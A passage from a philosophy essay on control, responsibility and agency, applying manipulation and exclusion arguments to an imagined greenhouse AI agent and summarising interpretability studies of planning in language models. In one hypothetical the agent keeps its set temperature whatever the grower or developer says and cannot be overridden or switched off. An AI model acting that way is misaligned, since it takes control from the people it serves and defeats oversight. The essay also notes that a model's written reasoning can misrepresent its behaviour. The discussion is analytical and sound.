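Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible for the killing in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. His core idea, explained in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), is that an act can meet every condition compatibilists set for responsibility and still come from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond the agent's control.

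Alfred Mele's zygote argument places all the manipulation before birth. The goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary because she wants a certain event to occur 30 years later. Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state. She works out that the egg will grow into Ernie, a man with ideal self-control, who will deliberate rationally and decide to do what brings the event about. In Usher's example, he steals a wallet. The argument then runs:

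1. Ernie is not responsible for the event, because Diana designed him to bring it about.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

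Both arguments are about responsibility. Replacing "responsible" with "in control" would turn them into arguments about control, but it would also make the first premise much less plausible. Even if the neuroscientists control Plum, he controls the gun, because he would move it to follow Ms White if she moved.

### A trained agent in Plum's place

Suppose the greenhouse agent has to choose between two equally good repair firms, Northern at €900 and a rival at €850. In each of four cases, it gives Northern extra weight and books it, though it would choose the rival if Northern charged €3,000. In the first case, Northern's owner has a secret link to the agent and raises the firm's weight each time the agent compares offers. In the second, the developer took Northern's money and trained the agent to favour the firm, but can no longer interfere. In the third, growers who liked Northern rewarded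 the agent whenever it chose the firm. In the fourth, the firm's name appeared in flattering passages of the training text, and nobody intended this to influence the agent.

Pereboom's reasoning implies that if the agent isn't in control in the first case, it isn't in the last. But we have to specify what the agent controls. It controls whether the heater gets repaired, since it would find someone else if Northern cancelled. Northern's owner controls which firm gets the job when the prices are close, but not when they are far apart.

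The second case shows why these arguments matter more for machines than for people. Nobody has programmed a human being as the neuroscientists programmed Plum, but developers routinely train AI systems to have particular dispositions. A reply to Pereboom that relies on ordinary people having no designer would therefore not apply to an AI agent.

The "hard-line" reply accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. Many people find this hard to believe when neuroscientists are adjusting Plum's thoughts by radio. The parallel claim about control is easier to accept, because a thing can control something while under someone else's control. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, follows *Elbow Room* in holding that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing without ending its autonomy, by controlling the external factors that, through its own mechanisms, lead it to act in predictable ways. The grower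 might do this to a contractor by offering a bonus for finishing before the frost. But Northern's owner changes the agent's own weights, which is more intrusive than offering it a good price. This could reduce the agent's control as well as direct it, for example if the agent went on booking Northern after a string of failed repairs.

### Looking for a relevant difference

A "soft-line" reply holds that manipulated agents do differ from normal ones. Usher bases his on robust causation, an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. The link between shooting someone in the heart and their death is robust because it holds under almost any conditions, while the link between shooting someone in the leg and their death is sensitive because it holds only if, say, no help arrives. Usher proposes measuring robustness by the share of similar possible situations in which the effect still occurs, which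 is close to Shepherd's success rate.

Usher holds that a responsible agent is the earliest source of robust causation for an outcome, and must also be able to reason about means and ends and act for long-term aims. He illustrates robustness with William James's comparison between Romeo and iron filings. A card placed between the filings and a magnet stops them, while Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet. In the first of Pereboom's cases, the neuroscientists would counter almost any disturbance, so the robust chain goes back to them. In the last case, Plum's character came from countless genetic and social influences, and a small change in any of them might have changed it, so the robust chain starts with him.

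This makes responsibility a matter of degree. According to Usher, it depends on the difference between how much control the agent exercises and how much the manipulator exercises over the agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent reaches its aim in 90 situations out of 100 and that its maker could make it adopt that aim in 80. The simplest version of Usher's rule gives 90 − 80 = 10. If the maker could do so in only 20, the result would be 70. The agent's share of the responsibility therefore falls as its developer gets better at training, even if the agent's performance stays the same. This may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't measure how good the agent is at getting heaters repaired.

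Usher takes the hard line that Ernie is responsible for the theft, because Diana's plan depends on everything happening exactly as she predicted. If something intervened to make it rain that day, she could do nothing to rescue the plan. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, whose theory is otherwise similar, assume that Diana could ensure the theft in a very wide range of circumstances, and conclude that Ernie isn't responsible.

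The disagreement about Diana's control depends on when the circumstances change. If they change after she has made the zygote, she is helpless, as Usher says. But she has a great deal of control if the universe is different beforehand, because she would know and could make a different zygote. She could also have planned for a different event if she had wanted one. Unlike Diana, AI developers can't foresee what a model will do in 30 years, but after making it they can test it in thousands of situations and retrain it if they dislike the results.

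Usher also suggests that good education can be distinguished from indoctrination because it produces people with varied values, while indoctrination gives everyone the same ones. One could apply this test to AI by training the greenhouse agent 100 times, each with a different random initialisation. If 97 of the resulting agents favoured Northern, something in the training would be reliably producing that preference. If 52 favoured Northern and 48 its rival, the preference would depend more on chance.

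But uniformity alone wouldn't show that the developer was in control. All 100 agents might recommend insulation because it saves fuel. To find out whether the developer controls a preference, one would have to ask the developer to train agents to have the opposite preference and see how often that succeeds.

Makers have a further advantage that no human manipulator has. The abstract of Dennett's 2019 lecture quotes Sam Harris's remark that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings". Dennett agrees, but adds that loving your strings includes protecting them from people who would make you their puppet, and that this requires keeping your thinking private. An AI agent has little privacy from a company that can copy it. Suppose each message the company might send has an independent 2% chance of persuading the agent to do something. A person who can send only one message will probably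 fail. The company can try 200 messages on copies first, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If the company sends that message to the original under the same conditions, it should work again. A company with a copy of the agent could use this method to control the original, even if the company had no part in training it.

### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza accept that a mechanism can respond to reasons and still not be the agent's own, as with hypnosis or brainwashing, so they also require ownership. An agent makes a mechanism its own by coming to see itself as the source of its acts, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame it for them, and basing both views on suitable evidence.

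Even a manipulated agent may meet this condition. In a passage that Usher quotes, Fischer judges that the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate by radio has taken responsibility for his mechanism, because it is the one on which he always acts and he needn't know the details of how it works. Usher objects that most people regard manipulated agents as less responsible, and cites experiments to support this. But those experiments concern how people judge blame, so they don't show whether Plum controls his own hand.

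The planning program has no view of itself, so it owns nothing in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. A language model can produce the sentence "I take responsibility for this booking", but it may do so because developers trained it to produce such sentences. The sentence would count as ownership only if it reflected a view that the model had formed from evidence about its own acts, and we can't establish that from the sentence alone.

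Margaret Boden offers a different way to judge how far behaviour comes from a system itself. In her account, a system has more autonomy if its past experience has shaped its mechanisms, if those mechanisms arose within it instead of being designed from outside, and if it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler pictures these criteria as the axes of an "autonomy space". Craig Reynolds's simulated flock illustrates the second. Each virtual bird follows three simple rules, which keep it near its neighbours without crowding them, and at about their speed. The flock moves round obstacles together, although the rules cover only the movement of individual birds.

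The greenhouse's thermostat scores zero on all three axes. A version of the planning program that revised its estimate of heat loss after every wrong forecast would score a little on the first. The AI agent may score higher if it keeps notes on which contractors were reliable and revises its own working instructions, though its developer could probably still replace both. The thermostat scores zero even though it is better than most people at holding a steady temperature, because Boden's scale measures how much of a controller's behaviour comes from itself, not how well it controls other things.

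Wheeler thinks even a high score would not amount to full autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent also has to form its own plan for its life and revise it from experience. He adds that we would need an account of the self to explain what makes such a plan the agent's own. There is no agreed account even for people. This makes it harder to say whether a machine could govern itself by principles it accepts, but a machine can be in control of a heater without a life plan.

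### People who initiate and supervise

Nyholm argued in 2018 that AI systems act in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage, rather than independently of people. List grants that many current systems are reactive. A self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination, and many language models produce text only in response to a prompt. But he claims that such systems have free will only while they are making choices, and compares them in between to hibernating animals. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance.

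List is right that a system that waits for a prompt can still control things afterwards. A plumber may start work only when a customer calls, but the call doesn't give the customer control of the wrench. Someone who starts a process may have little control over how it continues, as when a person lights a bonfire and it spreads.

Supervision is a better reason to credit people with control, but only if they can intervene in time. If the grower reads the AI agent's plans every morning and can cancel any of them, she and the agent both have some control over the repairs. If she only reads a summary once a week, the agent may already have paid a contractor who won't return the money. Whether Nyholm's description fits an agent could therefore change from day to day, depending on whether anyone is supervising it.

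### Control along a chain

A maker who controls a machine may not control every outcome the machine controls, because he may control the wrong feature of the machine. The grower controls the temperature through the thermostat because he controls its dial. But a developer might be able to make the AI agent write in any style he likes, and that ability wouldn't give him control over which firm the agent chooses to repair the heater.

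To control a result, a person who controls the right feature must also know which setting leads to which result. Someone who can give the agent any instruction, but can't tell which one would keep the greenhouse warm until March, controls the instructions but not the temperature in March.

Unreliable links weaken control further. Suppose the agent understands the grower's request correctly 90% of the time, picks a competent contractor 90% of the time, and the contractor fixes the heater 90% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the grower's success rate is

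0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

With ten such links, it would be about 0.35. Feedback can make up for much of the loss. If the grower can see that the heater is still cold and has time for one more attempt, with the same independent chances, her success rate with three links rises to

1 − (1 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.93

A maker who loses access loses this means of correction. Similarly, a founder who died in 1900 may have chosen her company's purpose and written its rules, but she doesn't control what it does today. List quotes the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own and are not puppets controlled by outside forces.

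When the maker, the user and the machine all have the same aim, it is hard to tell whether control passes through the machine or stops there, because the result is the same either way. It becomes clear when their aims differ. Suppose the grower told the AI agent to keep the greenhouse at 20 °C all year, but now wants it at 5 °C for a weekend. If she tells the agent and it lets the air cool, her control passes through it to the temperature. If it holds 20 °C whatever she tells it, and neither she nor the developer can override it or switch it off, control over the temperature stops at the agent, even though the developer built it and she gave it the goal.

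## What inside a machine does the controlling, and whether it needs a mind

Suppose the AI agent keeps the greenhouse at 20 °C whatever the grower or the developer tells it, so that the agent has final control over the temperature. Many people would still say that the electricity in its chips causes everything it does and that its goal plays no part.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this thought its most careful form, though he was writing about human minds. His exclusion argument starts from the idea that if physical states are enough to produce an act, they leave nothing for mental states to do. Suppose the agent emails a repair firm at noon. Adapted to this case, the argument runs as follows:

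1. The physical state of the chips just before noon was enough to produce the email. (Kim assumes more generally that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.)
2. The agent's goal of getting the heater repaired is not the same thing as that state of the chips, since different chips in a different state could carry the same goal.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in coincidences such as two assassins' bullets hitting the same heart at the same moment.
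4. The email was not a coincidence of this kind.
5. Therefore the goal did not cause the email.

If the argument works, it also works for people, with neurons in place of chips. It may also apply below the level of circuits. The electrons in a transistor are enough to determine whether it switches, so by the same reasoning only the electrons would cause anything. Kim denied that his argument extends downwards like this, while critics such as Ned Block thought it did. Anyone who says that "only the circuits" cause the machine's behaviour needs a reason for not applying the same reasoning to circuits.

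Kim would probably have denied that the goal and the state of the chips are separate things. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he held that we can define a belief or an intention by what it does and then look for the physical state that does it. If a state of the chips plays the role of the agent's goal, the goal causes whatever that state causes. Kim thought this approach failed for the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts. On his view, the argument is therefore a much bigger problem for consciousness than for a machine's goals.

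### States that make a difference

James Woodward, and List with his co-author Peter Menzies, reply that a cause has to make a difference to whether the effect happens, and that a sufficient condition may not do so. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson tile, so the tile's being red made the difference.

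List gives a test that consists of two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. A mental state is the difference-making cause of a person's action if both are true:

- If the person did not have the state, they would not perform the action.
- If the person had the state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

The test can be tried on the email. Suppose the chips were in exact state *x*₁ just before noon, and that these are the states they might most easily have been in instead:

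| Exact state of the chips | Does the agent have the goal of getting the heater repaired? | Does it send the email? |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ (actual) | Yes | Yes |
| *x*₂ | Yes | Yes |
| *x*₃ | Yes | Yes |
| *y* | No | No |

If the chips had not been in *x*₁, they might well have been in *x*₂ or *x*₃, and the email would still have gone out. The exact state therefore fails the test, even though it was enough to produce the email. The goal passes because the agent sends the email in every state where it has the goal and does not send it in the state where the goal is absent.

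In their 2009 paper, List and Menzies showed that this result depends on the case. If the machine would act the same way however its hardware carried the goal, then the goal makes the difference and the exact physical state does not, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. If the action would follow from only one exact state, that state makes a difference too. One therefore has to examine the particular machine to find out whether to attribute its action to its goal or its circuitry.

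In the earlier case, two repair firms had identical prices and a rounding error tipped the agent towards one of them. The agent's goal made a difference to whether it booked a repair, but not to which firm it booked, because the same goal would have led it to book the other firm in similar circumstances. List's requirement therefore excludes choices that depend on a rounding error, such as this choice of firm.

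There is good reason to think that computers often resemble the table. A program can behave the same way on different makes of chip whose electrical states have little in common. Woodward makes a similar point about experiments in which neuroscientists read a monkey's intention to reach for a target from recordings of its brain. Many different patterns of neural firing go with the same intention and the same reach.

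The philosopher John Campbell explains the idea with control variables, which are things we can change to systematically change something else. A thermostat's dial is a control variable for air temperature. In a passage that List quotes, Campbell says that psychological states are control variables for what people do, and that "at the physical level, there are no control variables" for the outcomes that interest us. List adds that giving people information or a motive usually influences them more effectively than interfering with their brains.

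Campbell's denial is too strong for a computer. If the planning program stores its target in binary, 20 is 10100 and 18 is 10010, so an engineer could lower the greenhouse temperature two degrees by changing the voltages that hold two of the digits. But she would have to know which voltages stood for the target, and the program might store the number somewhere else after a restart. Changing the target through the program's settings would work every time. A machine does have physical control variables, but one usually needs the higher-level description to find them.

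A control variable is not itself a controller; the dial, for example, has no aim and corrects nothing. In List's sense, a system has "causal control" over its actions when its own goals and representations are among the control variables for those actions. Such a system could still have little control in Shepherd's sense if its actions seldom achieved the goal.

### Whether this is causation or only explanation

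A defender of Kim can object that the test identifies the most useful explanation, not the cause. Mentioning the goal helps us understand the email, but a cause has to produce its effect, and the goal did not move any electrons.

This objection is hard to answer if causing something means producing it by passing on energy or force. But that account of causation has trouble with ordinary cases. When the reading rises above 20.5 °C, the thermostat turns the heater off and the greenhouse cools. The thermostat passes no energy or force to the air and only stops the heater from warming it. An engineer would still say the thermostat caused the cooling.

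The objection also matters less for control than for causation in general. On the accounts of Dennett and Shepherd, whether one thing controls another depends on what would happen if the aim or the circumstances were different. The counterfactuals describe this dependence in the machine, regardless of who is explaining it, and can be checked by changing the goal and seeing whether the action changes. Even a critic who reserves the word "cause" for the electrons has to accept that the agent would not have sent the email without its goal.

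The objection has more force against another step in List's reasoning, where he asks whether a system's behaviour is *best explained* by its goals. The best explanation may depend on who needs it. Laplace's imagined intelligence could follow every electron and would not need to mention goals. List answers that the usefulness of explaining behaviour by goals is evidence that the goals are real, much as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence for gravity. He could add that even Laplace's intelligence would calculate that the email would have gone out from *x*₂ as well as from *x*₁.

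### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

Christian List attributes free will to a system if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions.

A thermostat can satisfy both counterfactuals. At 19.3 °C it turns the heater on because its set-point is 20 °C. It would not have done so with a set-point of 15 °C, and with a set-point of 20 °C it would do so on any other night when the air was that cold. List denies it free will for a different reason. Describing it as a switch is simpler than describing it as a device that "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to heat it, and explains just as much. His verdict is therefore not evidence that the thermostat lacks control of the temperature.

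List withholds it from a chess computer on the same grounds, since a rule that takes each position to the next would explain its play. This argument is less convincing. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, so nobody could write the rule out position by position. The only practical way to state it is that the program plays the legal move that scores highest on its formula, which brings back both the options and the goal. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. He also says that a system may qualify if it is too complex for other explanations to be feasible, and a strong chess program seems to come close, since most players can best guess its next move by looking for a good one.

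List gives no final verdict on language models. Critics call them "stochastic parrots", meaning they produce statistically likely text without stable beliefs behind it, and their answers can indeed change with the wording of a question. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might be useful for predicting text, so training could produce them. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that models trained on text contain internal numbers that track where places are and when events happened. But a model can contain information without using it, so researchers have to change an internal state to find out whether it affects what the model does.

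### Changing a plan inside a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks. The researchers trained a second model that re-expresses much of this activity as 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few kinds of text and often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the original model runs, and see what it writes.

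Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the couplet with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the ending changed too, but only if they made the change at the line break.

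Lindsey and colleagues also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about a silver moon, it wrote of "the meadow's verdant green". This resembles List's two counterfactuals, since the model wrote towards another word without the "rabbit" feature and usually wrote towards "rabbit" with it, even in poems about something else. The feature also affected the words in between, as a plan would.

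The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes. No one outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on the same model, so researchers in 2026 turned to models that anyone can download.

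*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for what counts as a plan. An internal state must cause the model both to produce a certain word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", but that doesn't help it choose the next word, "is". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", however, the model does need to look ahead, because it has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant".

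They tested five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. When a model had chosen correctly, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tended to write anyway. In this task, the models planned only one word ahead. On rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but even they seldom prepared for it far in advance.

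*What's the plan?* (2026), another study of open models, reports broader success. It describes changing planned words in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding the average difference between a model's internal activity on two kinds of prompt. The changes affected both the planned word and the text leading up to it.

A smaller study found a large effect that differed from the one Anthropic had described. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) suppressed the natural rhyme in a two-billion-parameter model and added a feature for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when he made the change at the last token before the rhyming word. He first called this position a planning site. In a July 2026 correction, he reported that the same change at the line break does nothing in the small models he tested.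 These models seem to select a rhyme only when they are about to write it, so no plan guides the rest of the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' internal activity at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a run on a poem with a different rhyme. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, the new line followed the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break.

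All these models can write a second line that rhymes, and a reader could not tell from the verse which of them had been guided by a plan at the line break. This is a problem for tests that rely on behaviour alone, such as the one the philosopher Frank Martela proposed in a 2025 paper on what he calls functional free will. He told ZME Science that something has free will if we can't understand its behaviour from the outside without assuming that it makes free choices. He applied List's three conditions to an imaginary military drone and to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to set itself tasks in the computer game Minecraft and writes code to carry them out. He concluded that both qualify.

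The condition about causal control concerns which internal states cause a system's behaviour, and two systems that behave the same way can differ in this. Ma and Rui's method can detect this difference, at least for rhymes. So Martela may be right that we can't predict Voyager without mentioning its goals, even if Voyager doesn't meet the condition. Martela's test is a reasonable guide when we can observe only behaviour, but any evidence from inside the machine should override its results.

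Planning a rhyme a few words ahead is also very different from managing a heater repair that takes a month. An AI agent usually writes its longer plans down, so a researcher could edit the written plan and see whether the agent's actions change to match. If the greenhouse agent had noted that it would call Northern on Monday, the researcher could change the note to name the rival and see which firm the agent called. The note alone would not be enough evidence because, as Lindsey and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what it does. To show that a plan controls the outcome, rather than just starting the process, the researcher would also have to disturb the agent along the way. With the poem, this could mean forcing an unsuitable word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model still reached "rabbit".

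### The pilot and her duplicate

Even if a machine's goals make the difference to what it does, many people would say that it has no mind and so isn't in control. They may mean that it doesn't represent what it is aiming at, that it understands nothing, that it isn't conscious, or that nothing matters to it. One thought experiment can help separate these objections.

A pilot lands an airliner in a gusty crosswind. When a gust pushes the nose to the left, she presses the right pedal, and if the approach goes badly she climbs away and tries again. In 100 such approaches, she lands safely at the first attempt 98 times. A duplicate that matched her atom for atom but had no experiences would be what philosophers call a zombie. Light from the runway would still guide its hands, but it would have no experience of seeing the runway.

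The duplicate represents its aim as well as she does, because the same states of its brain stand for the centre line of the runway and guide its feet. Shepherd's original definition, which measures success at carrying out a plan, might apply to both. Some devices have no such representation. The governor on James Watt's steam engines had two weighted arms that swung outwards as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve as they rose. It held the engine close to a speed that depended on the weights and the linkage, but no part of it represented that speed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that a system can regulate something without representing anything.

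Judged by what happens under disturbance, the governor controlled the engine, even though it didn't represent an aim. Control therefore doesn't require representing an aim, but doing so makes a controller much more versatile. Someone has to adjust the governor's parts to make it hold a new speed. The pilot can change runways when told to by radio, and she can plan for a runway she can't see yet.

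### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that language models can act successfully without being intelligent. An event page from the Moritz College of Law describes a lecture in which he makes the stronger claim that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

Floridi's definition of an agent, however, requires less than control. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier points out that Floridi and Jeff Sanders counted anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent, and accepted that this makes no distinction between a person and an earthquake. An earthquake has large effects on a city but doesn't control it, because it isn't aiming to bring the city into any particular state. Showing that a machine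 controls something requires evidence like that from the greenhouse thermometer or the edited poems.

A machine can succeed at a narrow task without understanding it, as the thermostat shows. John Searle's thought experiment makes the same point about a more complicated task. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following an enormous rule book, and people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. But suppose the symbols entering the room come from sensors in the greenhouse, and those leaving it operate the heater. With a good enough rule book, the room keeps the plants alive whether or not anyone or anything in it understands what the room is doing.

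Understanding helps a controller succeed in circumstances that the author of the rule book did not foresee. Suppose ice blocks the airliner's speed sensor and the reading falls to an impossible value. A pilot who understands how the sensor works will distrust it and fly by the engine power and the angle of the nose. A simple autopilot might dive to regain speed that it had never lost. The planning program in the greenhouse failed in a similar way because of a faulty sensor. If understanding means grasping how things are connected, it will show up in the success rate across enough kinds of trouble, and the duplicate will do as well as the pilot.

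Being able to do something is different from being able to explain how one does it. Most people couldn't explain how they keep a bicycle upright, for example. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, it wrongly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

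Floridi's denial that these systems have intentions looks doubtful if an intention is a state that represents a result and guides the steps towards it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" feature did something like this on a very small scale. If he means conscious intentions, the rhyming experiments have no bearing on his claim.

### Borrowed aims

Other critics say that a machine's success depends on human understanding that Floridi leaves out. Van Lier argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who knows what to ask for and what to correct. On this view, the user and the model together are the agent, and the intelligence comes from the user. Similarly, Carrigan (2023) writes in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* that ChatGPT is a costly engineering project that companies constantly monitor and direct, not a free-standing system that improves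 itself.

Both describe chatbots of 2023 fairly well. When a user rewrites a request five times until the answer suits her, she has much of the control over the final text. But both, like Nyholm's account of supervised machines, fit the greenhouse agent only while someone is correcting it. Van Lier also discusses laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out, and leaves open whether this is autonomy or only a high level of automation. In either case, the system controls the experiments, provided it can still reach its target result when a reaction doesn't go as expected.

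A subtler version of the criticism is that the thermostat has no aim of its own, because the number 20 in it means 20 °C only by human convention. But the set-point also has a role that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Even if nobody could read the dial, the thermostat would keep returning the air to the same temperature until the fuel ran out.

The pilot's aims also come partly from other people. The airline chose the destination, the controller on the ground chose the runway, and her instructors taught her what a good landing is, but she still controls the aircraft. In *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Striano makes a similar comparison about responsibility. He writes that holding the people who trained a machine responsible for everything it later does would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for the article he is writing. The pilot differs in that she could refuse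 to fly for her own reasons. Whether a machine could do the same matters for moral autonomy, but it doesn't affect how well the machine lands a plane.

### Consciousness

The duplicate lacks only consciousness. Its feet move as the pilot's do in every gust, so it also lands 98 approaches out of 100 and has the same degree of control. List uses zombies to make the corresponding point about free will. He thinks a zombie could act on beliefs and desires, choose between alternatives and control its actions without experiencing anything. Conversely, something could have rich experiences and control nothing.

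Some philosophers reject the thought experiment. Dennett denies that zombies are coherent, because he thinks anything that did everything the pilot's brain does would be conscious. If he is right, a machine that matched the pilot in every function would be conscious, so it could not be denied control for lack of consciousness.

One can also reject the thought experiment by holding that consciousness has effects in the brain that its physical states could not produce alone. The duplicate would then fly differently, and perhaps crash. Consciousness would be part of how people control things, but it wouldn't follow that all control requires it. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s, and hardly anyone thinks that their autopilots are conscious.

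Some human control also seems to bypass awareness. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman who, after carbon monoxide poisoning, could not say whether a slot in front of her was upright or tilted. When they asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card to the correct angle as she reached out. She was conscious, but her control of the card did not depend on being able to report the slot's angle.

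Closer to Truth's *Mitchell's Free Agents* reports that the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell finds acts of what he considers free will in creatures that lived before consciousness evolved. Others hold that only something conscious can act, and Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act. List acknowledges that on some views agency requires consciousness, but prefers definitions that build in fewer assumptions. This is partly a choice about words. The passengers would care more about what the duplicate does to the aircraft than about how "control" is defined, and anyone who reserves that word for conscious beings will still need another word for what the duplicate does.

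### Having something at stake

Some writers think that machines are missing a stake in the outcome. If an aircraft crashes, the pilot will die, but the autopilot has nothing to lose. List quotes the biologist Keith Farnsworth, who says that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that none of them is "a Kantian whole", meaning a thing whose parts exist both for and by means of the whole, as the heart keeps the body alive and the body keeps the heart alive. An organism has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits or it will die, so its most basic aims come from what it is and nobody had to set them.

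This may well explain why some aims belong to a creature more deeply than a set-point belongs to a thermostat, but it is harder to see why it should determine who is in control. Someone who flies a drone from an office risks nothing when it lands, yet can land it well. A surgeon controls the scalpel though only the patient's life is in danger. High stakes can even reduce control, as they did for Nic, the basketball player who missed his free throw when the game depended on it.

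Having something at stake improves control only if the controller responds to it. Fear might make the pilot check the fuel twice. The thermostat also has something to lose, in a thin sense, if a hard freeze in the greenhouse could crack its casing, but it still turns on the heater at 19.5 °C, just as it would without that risk.

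## What managing requires beyond controlling

Managing something means controlling it through others who make their own choices. For example, if an AI agent manages a greenhouse and the heater fails, the agent can't mend it and has to hire a contractor, who decides whether and how to do the work.

### The parts of management

A manager sets goals for other people, allocates the means, monitors what happens, corrects what goes wrong and answers for the result. The greenhouse agent does most of this when it asks Northern to have the heater working by Friday, pays a €200 deposit, reads the temperature log on Friday evening and calls the firm back because the air is at 12 °C. But the agent does not answer for the result. If the repair sets fire to a neighbour's shed, the neighbour will seek compensation from the grower or the firm.

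The agent monitors and corrects the contractor in a feedback loop, as it does with the heater. If it could put him into any state it wanted, it would control him as it controls the vents, and he would have no choices left to make. Managers usually have less control over people than over machines. They may still have more control over the result, because people deal with things that nobody told them to look for. For example, a contractor who finds a cracked gas pipe behind the heater will probably report it.

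Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School divided the work of running an organisation into three levels in *Planning and Control Systems* (1965). Strategic planning means setting and changing the organisation's objectives and choosing the resources and policies for attaining them. Management control means ensuring that the organisation obtains resources and uses them effectively and efficiently to meet those objectives. Operational control means ensuring that specific tasks are done effectively and efficiently.

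The thermostat and the planning program have only operational control. The agent exercises some management control when it weighs insulation against fuel and picks a contractor. The grower did the strategic planning when she decided to raise seedlings through the winter and spend €10,000 on it. The level of control doesn't depend on how difficult the work is. The planning program searches through trillions of schedules and is still at the operational level, while the grower could make a strategic decision simply by saying that she was giving up the greenhouse.

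The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer thought of management at every level as regulation. In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) and later books, he applied Ashby's law of requisite variety to whole organisations. Suppose a grower owns 40 greenhouses, each with a heater, a vent and a sprinkler, and each device has two settings. Together the greenhouses have 8^40, or about 10^36, possible states, and she can't prepare a response to each. Beer proposed reducing the variety that reaches the manager and multiplying the effect of her decisions. The grower might look only at greenhouses more than 3 °C from their target, and issue one standing order that closes all the vents at dusk. The people in each greenhouse must handle everything else, so Beer held that controlling a large organisation requires giving its parts a good deal of freedom.

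Chile's government hired him in 1971 to build such a system for its nationalised industries. Factories sent in figures by telex, and a computer program picked out the abnormal ones. A factory then had a set time to fix the problem before the level above heard of it. The project ended with the coup of 1973.

Beer's theory does not require the regulator to be a person, but it does require someone or something to decide the organisation's purpose. Beer treated this as the highest of five functions that any lasting organisation needs. The theory offers less guidance to a manager on dealing with a subordinate who would gain by hiding a problem from her.

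### The contractor's interests

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal wants a job done and the agent does it, so here the AI agent is the principal and the contractor is the agent. The contractor has his own aims and knows things the AI agent doesn't. He may know before the job that the heater is beyond repair, and once he starts, nobody sees how carefully he works.

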